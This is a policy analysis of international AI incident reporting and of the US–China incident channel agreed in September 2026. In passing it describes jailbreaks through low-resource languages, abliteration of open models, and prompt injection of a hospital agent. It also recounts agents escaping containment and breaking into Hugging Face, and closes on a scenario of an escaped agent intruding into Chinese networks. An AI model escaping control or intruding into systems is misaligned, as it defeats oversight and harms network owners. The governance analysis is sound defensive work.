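Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, broke each country's preparedness into 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions. Their team answered these from laws, official announcements and other public documents available by 31 August 2026. It then placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top to D. Two indicators matter most for a pool:

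| Tier | Reporting incidents and near misses | Sharing across borders |
|---|---|---|
| S | An official channel, a legal duty to report, a way to pass reports on and published records of handling incidents; also either coverage of near misses or official responses to incidents in public databases | An agreement with another country that explicitly covers AI, a joint warning or guidance, and a multinational exercise involving AI |
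| A | An official channel, a legal duty and published records of handling incidents | A multinational exercise involving AI, and either an agreement or joint guidance |
| B | A channel, a duty or a way to pass reports on; or both published handling and official responses | Any one of the three |
| C | Published handling of an incident or an official response to one | Membership of a network such as FIRST or APCERT |
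| D | None of these | None of these |
| **Countries in S or A** | **6 of 24** | **7 of 24** |

At most six of the 24 countries can therefore be in the top two tiers for both. The sample has 13 high-income countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, so the share worldwide would probably be much lower. The study does not combine the tiers into national scores or a ranking.

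In scoring countries, the team counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, and state law for the United States, so all four have a legal duty to report some AI incidents. They would still need an official channel and published records of handling a real case to reach tier A. General cybersecurity rules did not count, which excludes some of China's requirements, although its separate duty on generative AI providers might qualify. Britain had no known duty of this kind when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would bring its institute's test results to a pool, but perhaps few company reports.

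Even tier A is weak evidence that a country shares anything. A government could reach it on the cross-border indicator by joining one exercise, such as APCERT's in 2025, and signing joint guidance like that of the Five Eyes, without sending anyone an incident report. A country could also reach the top tier for reporting without covering near misses. On the other hand, the team could not credit secret exchanges and recorded a "no" wherever it found no public evidence. The results are best read as counting the countries that have the systems to contribute. Most of the 24 would need to build those systems first, whichever kind of pool they joined.

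### Designs between the two

One compromise is to give members different amounts of detail. Suppose an AI agent at a Canadian hospital changes patients' doses after reading a hidden instruction in a document. Canada's closest allies could receive the instruction and the agent's logs. Every other government with a named contact could receive the model version, the type of attack and advice on blocking it, and the public could receive a short notice. G7 governments have already discussed sorting countries by trust in a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, described in iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

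Sorting countries permanently into tiers would cause problems, though. A government that always received the short version would have little reason to send more than a short version back. And sometimes the least trusted government needs the most detail. If the Canadian agent ran on a Chinese model, a full account would be most useful to the developer in China. It would be better to decide access separately for each part of each report, as in the imagined toxin report to London, Brussels and Beijing, even though this takes officials more time.

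A small core could instead keep the full records and publish the lessons for everyone. The Paris signatories have agreed to do something similar for evaluations, by publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format and creating a public repository. Extending this to incidents would be fairly simple and need no agreement with China. But outsiders could not tell what the core had left out, and members might be quicker to publish the faults of other countries' models than their own. Publishing the number of withheld cases, and reviewing each one after a fixed period, would at least make selective publication easier to notice.

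Regional pools could exchange reports in a common format. A speaker at the United Nations called for "minimum practical compatibility" in incident reporting and other areas, which each country would implement as its institutions allow. Asia could build on APCERT and Europe on the CSIRTs Network, so officials would start with people they already knew. Japan could then report its own incidents to both China and the United States. It could not forward an American report to China without permission, so the regions would mostly exchange reports of incidents that nobody considered sensitive.

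MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with the United States and China and letting other countries join later. They imagine the talks growing into a network of specialist officials who meet regularly but have no power to regulate. The two countries have most of the evidence about frontier models, but they are the pair least likely to share it in detail, and countries that joined later would have to accept rules the two had written for themselves. The Paris group started without either country. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and invited more endorsements, and three more had joined by the next day. Such a group may find it easier to add other members than to persuade either the United States or China to join.

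Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend leaving national systems as they are and connecting them through common reporting fields, specialist contacts and agreed deadlines. They would test these in controlled pilots and joint exercises, and cite an exercise that the WHO ran with several countries in April 2026 to practise for a major outbreak. An exercise would be a low-risk way to test any of these designs, because governments could find out where a report stalled without revealing a real one.

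### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, are the hardest case for a closed pool. Some users edit the weights so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration. If an allied institute discovered that a popular open model gave expert help with a toxin, it could warn nine friendly governments, but people in every country could be running the model. The developer could release a safer version but could not withdraw the old one.

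The developer may also be outside the pool. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open, and that securing them is an unsolved technical problem that the United States and China would benefit from working on together. They warn the United States against using safety talks to press China to restrict open models, since China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. The American government promotes open models of its own.

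So far, governments have found it easier to publish criticism of a rival's open models than to discuss the faults with the rival. In September 2025 the American institute, CAISI, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents running on one of them were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American models tested. DeepSeek could read the findings, but so could anyone who wanted to exploit the weakness. Security researchers usually warn developers privately before publishing software flaws, and a similar warning would have given DeepSeek time to respond.

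Secrecy protects less when a model is open, because a rival can already download it and measure what it can do. Governments could therefore send every country the name and version of a faulty open model, along with a digital fingerprint of its weights file, and send the method for getting past its safeguards only to the developer and a few institutes. Companies that host models would need the warning as much as governments do, and they could use the fingerprint to find exact copies, but not altered ones. Hugging Face, the best known of these companies, signed the Paris declaration, in which developers acknowledged the risk from abliteration while defending the benefits of open models. Only five of the 24 countries in the November study were in the top two tiers for governing data, supply chains and open models, so many governments that received such a warning would have few rules under which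 to act on it.

### Countries that build no frontier models

Most countries would join a pool as users of other countries' AI. They see failures that developers miss, though an allied pool might treat them as outsiders with nothing to offer. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach, researchers at Brown University, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several languages for each request, they got GPT-4 to go along with 79% of them. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the speaker at the United Nations said that current models also often perform less safely in languages with limited digital data. An attacker in London with a translation program can exploit a weakness first found in Zulu.

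Some of these countries already take part in smaller groups. Kenya belongs to the AI institutes' network and Sierra Leone signed the Paris declaration. India is outside both but has a growing AI industry, and it has announced a national AI incident database, according to The Future Society. The database is meant to record safety failures, biased outcomes, security breaches and malicious use. If India used the OECD's common format, other governments could use its records to see how foreign models behave in a country with more than a billion people and dozens of widely spoken languages.

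A country without such a database could start by sending short reports of harm that include the language and the name of the product. A consumer protection office could write these reports. In return, the country's officials would need both a copy of the pool's lessons and a named contact who could take the problem to the developer and report back on what the developer had done.

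## Designs for a US–China incident channel, 2024 to early September 2026

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, but until September 2026 their governments had no dedicated channel for telling each other that a model had gone dangerously wrong. The two governments had held official talks on AI only once, in 2024. During 2026, researchers in both countries proposed what information such a channel could carry and who should answer it.

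### From Geneva to Beijing

The 2024 talks took place in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. The foreign ministry department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by other agencies. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to controls on chip exports. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project. They later agreed to a second round, which never took place.

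MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes generalists on the American side too. It argues that the talks did not survive the change of US administration because the institutions running them had neither technical expertise in frontier models nor authority over them. No agency had the job of keeping the talks going, and after Trump returned to office, his administration concentrated on chip exports.

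Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was fairly easy to agree on because neither country's restraint depended on the other's. An incident channel is harder to agree on because a warning achieves nothing unless the other country responds.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. A week earlier, press reports collected in the OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) had suggested that both governments were considering formal talks. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to impose while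 the countries were competing. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but neither he nor Trump mentioned incident reporting.

### Mythos and emergency planning

An Anthropic announcement on 7 April 2026 did much to change minds in Washington. The company said that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting talks with China. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that American officials were also worried that a Chinese company would build a model with similar hacking abilities. In June, Trump signed an executive order that encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release.

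People in China worried instead that their institutions might face attacks by Mythos without being able to use it for their own defence. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software, but none of them was Chinese, and the company's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. Shortly before the September talks, China's internet regulator publicly warned of extreme risks from losing control of AI.

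Three American policy specialists, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, discussed loss of control with researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in April. They concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They had travelled to argue for such dialogue, so their conclusion is hardly neutral, but the Chinese government's planning documents also suggest there is a basis for it.

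### What a report could give away

One worry is that an incident report would reveal what a model can do. The American executive order provides for classified tests of models' hacking abilities, partly because published thresholds could reveal the country's own cyber capabilities. A report that an American AI agent had broken into a power company by an unknown method might reveal as much about those capabilities.

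Incident reports can also expose a model's weaknesses. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, partly because it feared that foreign adversaries would get past those safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5. Officials with that fear would be very reluctant to send Beijing a prompt that had bypassed a model's safeguards.

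An incident report might show that one country depends on the other. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A full American account of the incident would have had to mention this help. A Chinese developer explaining a failure might have to describe how it trained its model, at a time when American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models.

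The accusations concern distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In June Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to help build its K3 model. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" that the Chinese government probably knew about. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless. Chinese officials would know that American officials might search any Chinese incident report for evidence of distillation.

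China has made accusations too. Its national vulnerability database described an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. If Anthropic reported a real fault in Claude through an official channel, China could cite the report as confirmation.

American officials also fear that China would demand concessions in return for joining a channel, or close it to punish the United States. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told senators in 2023 that Beijing opened and shut military channels to show pleasure or displeasure, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

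### What Chinese authors distrust

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, says Washington contradicts itself by wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese progress in AI as a threat and adding more restrictions. Her examples include limits on imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, and Bessent's suggestion of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. She also wants researchers to be able to take part in technical exchanges without risking their future travel.

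Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing an agenda, which left the United States to propose many of the topics. She proposes that the relevant agencies first name emergency contact points for AI and build a fuller crisis mechanism later. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, she warns that governments may increasingly mistake malfunctions for hostile acts. Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua, argues in the same volume that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much openness soon, and that there is more room for cooperation in civilian areas.

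Zhang (2025), in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management*, makes an older complaint about crisis channels in general, that the United States creates a crisis and then demands that China help manage it. His example is the 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House. Zhang still wants both governments to use their hotlines more often and with less notice. According to Carnegie Endowment (2021), a spokesman for China's defence ministry made a similar complaint in 2021, saying that Washington should not ask for a hotline while strengthening its forces in the region.

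The complaint easily extends to AI. If American companies race to build more dangerous models, Chinese officials may see an incident channel as a way for the United States to take more risks and explain itself afterwards. American officials could make the same complaint about Chinese companies that release powerful models for anyone to download.

### A narrow channel for technical facts

The most detailed design came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. After the Beijing summit, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) proposed a dedicated channel for urgent notification of AI incidents. Its examples of such incidents are a malfunctioning autonomous system, stolen model weights spreading across global networks, and a compromised AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

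Only the United States and China would take part, because they lead in frontier AI and a small group has fewer competing agendas. Participation would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. Both governments would formally recognise the channel, fund it and renew it periodically. They could later widen its scope or admit other countries.

Officials would use the channel to exchange technical facts about an incident, but not to assign responsibility, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. If one government blamed the other for an attack, they would handle it elsewhere. In the first hours of an incident, these limits would let a government describe what an AI agent was doing without admitting responsibility or accusing anyone. But officials could no longer use the channel for an incident once one government blamed the other, which is when misunderstanding might be most dangerous.

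IAPS would require notification only for incidents that endanger life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes problems that develop slowly. The Hugging Face breach would probably not have qualified, and the visa episode certainly would not. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy brief, would have governments report within 48 hours any AI incident that causes losses above $200,000, seriously harms more than one person or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. With thresholds this low, officials would soon be reporting routine business failures to each other. Under IAPS's threshold, years might pass between notifications, so IAPS wants the two sides to keep the channel working through regular exchanges outside emergencies.

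IAPS divides use of the channel into information sharing, incident notification and incident response, each with its own rules for when and how officials use it. It bases these tiers on the Frontier Model Forum's categories, but replaces "reporting" with "notification" because "reporting" suggests a duty to a regulator. Officials would presumably exchange findings in quiet periods, send a notice when a serious incident occurred, and stay in contact while engineers contained it. Both sides would need a common vocabulary for the notices, and IAPS suggests drawing on the OECD's common incident format and the AI Incident Database.

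Civilian agencies would run the channel, because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. The State Department, which already hosts the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link with Russia, could lead on the American side with support from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. Alternatively, the CAC could lead, which would involve Chinese technical experts sooner.

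Other researchers wanted a military line. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed one in early September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang worried that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A military officer could say that the response was unauthorised or still under investigation, whereas a civilian at CAISI might not know it had happened. The military and civilian channels would therefore cover different accidents, and a government might need both. Neither government publicly endorsed Jiang's proposal.

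### Unanswered calls

IAPS argues for a new channel partly because the old ones have worked badly. The two governments agreed on a presidential phone link in 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes most of the following attempts to communicate, not all of which used these links. The account of 2009 comes from a US Navy adviser at the time, quoted in Fortune.

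| Date | What had happened | The attempt to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship | The phone rang unanswered, and officials spoke about 24 hours later |
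| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | The top US general reached his counterpart and reassured him |
| 2022 | Pelosi visited Taiwan | The US defence secretary and top general could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused the US defence secretary's call |

Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential link went unanswered in both 1999 and 2001. But Pacific Forum reports that the link was not used in 2001, although China answered no American calls for 24 hours.

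They also object that the defence link requires 48 hours' notice, but that rule applies to ordinary calls. Under an annex on military crises, published by the USC US-China Institute, either side may request a call in a crisis without notice. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours and may decline. China's defence minister could therefore have taken the call in 2023 without breaking the rules. A faster procedure would still help with AI, since an agent can do a great deal of damage in 24 hours, but it would not compel either side to take a call.

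Routine exchanges would show IAPS that the line worked and that the right people knew each other, but they would be weak evidence that China would respond in a crisis. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but nothing happened.

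Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the United States to take risks near China. Chinese officials also have little authority to speak for themselves, and those who talk to a foreign government without permission may face charges of foreign influence. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* adds that subordinates tend to delay bad news for fear of punishment, and advises American officials not to read a slow reply as hostile. This problem would affect China's own warnings as well as its replies to American ones. A Chinese engineer who discovered that a model had escaped might hesitate to tell a superior, let alone Washington.

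China accepted the call in 2020, when it wanted to know whether an attack was coming, but refused calls in 1999 and 2023 after American actions that had angered it. It would probably accept a call warning of an AI danger that had not yet arrived. If an American AI agent had already accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, China would be more likely to refuse the call, as it did after the 1999 embassy bombing, which was also an accident.

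A written channel might help with such cases. Freeman and McFarland relay risk researcher Christian Ruhl's suggestion of a text-based hotline that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without replying to it. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm receipt without speaking for the government. For an AI incident, the first message could also include the model's name and the addresses to block, so the recipient could act before any leader had decided what to say.

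### Who would answer?

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The officials who know most about testing AI models have little power, and the powerful agencies know less about the models. It maps the agencies roughly like this:

| What the channel needs | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of frontier models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Research institutes, including members of CnAISDA |
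| Power over AI companies | No clear owner; Commerce can restrict exports | The CAC for online services; the industry ministry for standards |
| Cyber and security knowledge | The National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director | The state security and public security ministries; the military |
| Diplomacy | The State Department | The foreign ministry |
| Access to the leader | Bessent at the Treasury | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who has influence over the CAC |

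IAPS's American pairing of the State Department and CAISI would combine diplomacy with technical knowledge, but neither can order a developer to explain a failure. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations for a time. The NSA has more influence, but Chinese officials would have obvious reasons not to send details of a weakness to an American intelligence agency.

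The Chinese pairing of the foreign ministry and the CAC looks stronger in theory. The foreign ministry lacks the technical knowledge and rank to direct other agencies, but the CAC has power over companies and a short route to the leadership. That should help a warning from Washington reach someone senior, but it would not necessarily produce a quick answer, since officials would still wait for leaders to agree on one.

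A government also cannot warn others about an incident that its companies have not told it about. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products, while none of the Chinese ones did. These figures cover only public reporting, so Chinese companies may tell their government more. American companies publish more, but no comprehensive federal law requires them to report AI incidents.

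Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that AI is advancing too fast to wait for better reporting. Their argument is convincing for receiving warnings, which mainly requires a known contact with technical help, but less so for sending them. Until domestic reporting improves, the channel would mostly carry news of incidents that had become public or that a company wanted its government to know about.

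Before the September talks, American officials considered asking American and Chinese AI companies to police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a source quoted by Chen. This would rely less on government agencies, and engineers could talk directly to people who understood the problem. But China's rules on unpublished software flaws would limit what its companies could send, and American companies would be sharing weaknesses with firms that the US government accuses of copying them.

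### A standing dialogue

In September IAPS published a broader plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend regular meetings at which officials would agree on definitions, share information about risks and incidents, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases.

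This plan adds some pooling to the earlier notification proposal. It also brings the military back in, by drawing cybersecurity representatives from both military and civilian bodies and by using existing defence channels to handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone behaving unexpectedly near a ship. This fills a gap in the civilian channel but exposes part of the dialogue to the disputes that IAPS had tried to avoid.

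The model for such a channel is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Its working group met in April and November 2025 despite months of trade tension, Reuters reported, and again in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). Godek and Elmgren conclude that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

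China cancelled even this dialogue's meetings after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. When the working group resumed in Honolulu in 2024, it had not met since December 2021, according to VOV, Vietnam's state broadcaster. A similar gap would do limited damage to work on definitions, which could wait, but much more to emergency notification. The two governments would therefore be wise to let their duty officers keep exchanging messages when the meetings stop.

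The maritime talks also have an advantage that AI talks would lack, because the officers who attend work for the forces whose ships and aircraft meet at sea. Many people with comparable experience of AI failures work for companies such as Anthropic and Moonshot, so the industry representatives in IAPS's subgroups would have to supply much of the information the officials discussed.

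## The US–China channel agreed in September 2026

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government announced it in a single sentence and gave no rules for using it. American officials have since described it as a way for either country to warn the other promptly, which need not lead to any shared record of incidents.

### One agreement, two texts

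US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and said the top two AI powers needed to become more transparent with each other, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI". According to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks, and by the next day China had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

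China accepted some version of it within the week. Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and late on the last day the American government published a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own text on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

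| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The incident channel | They "agreed to establish" it | They agree "to establish" it |
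| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |

The two texts probably cover the same technology, because the Trump administration uses SI for all AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government's text kept "AI". The US government treated the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese government had only agreed to create it. But both governments promised to establish the channel, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also describes it as yet to be set up.

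Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum was separate from the leaders' eight agreed outcomes, one of which was the AI dialogue and channel. Officials would presumably report an accident with a naval drone through the military arrangement and a failure at an AI company through the AI channel. It is less obvious which they would use to warn about a military AI system that had responded automatically to suspicious activity on a civilian network.

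The governments also want different things from the dialogue. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to China's foreign ministry that a narrow warning mechanism was closer to the American approach to AI than the Chinese one. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This disagreement could easily stall the dialogue, but it matters less for the warning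 channel, because duty officers can exchange warnings without agreeing on who should set global rules.

### What happened in November

Progress after the summit was slow, at least in public. On 3 October Axios published an interview with Bessent headlined *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), so the US may still have had a detailed plan to present to China. Five days later a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the "competent authorities" without naming them, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

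In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, repeating the promise made seven weeks earlier in September. The exchange of testing practice was a useful addition, because officials will understand a warning about a failed test much more easily if they already know how the other country tests its models.

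Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and then, much more narrowly, that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Both versions go further than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither requires anyone to report an incident.

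The Reuters story does not mention the channel or a session of the dialogue. It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), had predicted that it would be held in Shenzhen. The leaders discussed AI there, so the governments may count their meeting as the session. It is also unclear whether either government could yet send a warning through the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

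### Triggers, staff and deadlines

A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. IAPS had already proposed answers to most of the open questions:

| Question | What officials have said publicly | What IAPS proposed |
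|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | A "serious" incident involving the sender's own models | A danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Who staffs each end? | Nothing specific | The State Department with CAISI; the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration |
| How fast is a reply due? | Warnings should be prompt, but there is no stated deadline for replies | No long notice period, and regular exchanges to keep the line working |
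| What detail does the sender give? | Nothing specific | Technical facts, without blame or intelligence |
| What happens next? | Nothing specific | Contact while engineers contain the incident, then a review |

Officials have described the trigger differently each time. In September Bessent spoke of threats to national security, then the leaders agreed on "incidents" without qualification, and in November Bessent spoke of serious ones. A more basic problem, according to Huxiu, is who decides that a threat is serious. If the sender decides, it can keep quiet about anything embarrassing, but if the recipient decides, it can demand an explanation of every failure it reads about.

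The two governments could compromise by agreeing on a short list of events that always require a warning and leaving the rest to the sender's judgement, much as the health regulations do with smallpox and a few other diseases. The list could start with an AI agent that has entered the other country's networks and stolen model weights that may have reached that country. Officials can usually recognise these events without first agreeing on how to measure harm.

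A narrow trigger would exclude at least one reported near miss. According to Huxiu's summary of a CNN report, an intelligence analyst at the US military's special operations command used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to analyse a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the case.

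CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. Huxiu infers that it prompted the channel, but the evidence is weak, because the two governments were already preparing to discuss AI in mid-September and neither has linked the events. China had an obvious interest in knowing that a chatbot's mistake had nearly put American troops on one of its ships, but no American official would have wanted to report it, and nothing announced so far would clearly require them to. The agreement on human involvement would not have helped much either, because people were involved throughout and most of them believed the report.

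IAPS's staffing plan looks sensible, but the governments have so far relied on their trade negotiators. Fudan University researchers noted in May that the trade teams were coordinating AI because they had a frequent and fairly stable channel, although the participants in the AI talks had not been finalized. Bessent's access to Trump would help if a warning required a quick decision. But the Treasury is poorly suited to interpreting the logs of a runaway agent, so it would need CAISI or another technical agency on call. He Lifeng's office would need similar help. Huxiu found that China had not publicly named anyone to run its side of the channel.

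Using the trade teams also creates a risk that IAPS's civilian design tried to limit. The officials who argue about tariffs would also be expected to believe each other in an emergency, and if trade talks broke down, the warning line might stop working too. The ministers could keep political responsibility while technical duty officers on both sides exchanged messages without waiting for a trade meeting.

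Replies would need two deadlines, perhaps an hour to acknowledge a message and a day to answer it, because officials would have to question companies and consult their leaders before answering. If there were only one deadline, a government would probably insist on the longer one, and the sender would wait that day without knowing whether anyone had read the warning.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face a crisis. It came out a few hours before the White House released its fact sheet, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement, but its advice still applies because the channel has no operating rules.

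Routine use of the channel has to include more than the test calls and holiday greetings exchanged on the older defence link. A better exercise would give both sides an invented incident, such as a fault in a Chinese model used by American hospitals, and a few hours to find out who could fix it. This would show whether the duty officer could reach an engineer.

### An escaped agent reaches China

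Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that gets out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It rents servers in Singapore, breaks into a Chinese cloud company and starts using the company's machines to look for others. The developer discovers this at night and tells the US government. Officials in Washington want China to stop the agent, but they don't want to explain how the model works. A first message might contain the following:

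| What the warning includes | How China could use it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has left an American company's control, and no government directed it | To avoid treating the intrusion as an attack by the US government | That the company lost control |
| The internet addresses and stolen accounts the agent is using | To block the addresses and reset the accounts | Very little, since victims can see most of this themselves |
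| Digital fingerprints of the files it leaves behind | To find other affected machines | Almost nothing about the model |
| How it behaves, such as renting servers and trying stolen passwords | To recognise it at new addresses | Some of its abilities |
| Whether the developer can switch off the model | To judge how long the problem will last | Where the model is running |
| A contact and the time of the next message | To ask questions and report what it finds | Nothing sensitive |

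The fifth item may be the most valuable, because Chinese engineers would want to know immediately whether an agent had copied its model's weights to China or only its software. An agent consists of a model and ordinary software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. If only the software has reached China, it has to keep sending requests to the model on the developer's servers, and the developer can stop every copy by refusing them. If the agent has also copied the weights, it can run without the developer, and Chinese engineers have to find each machine that holds a copy.

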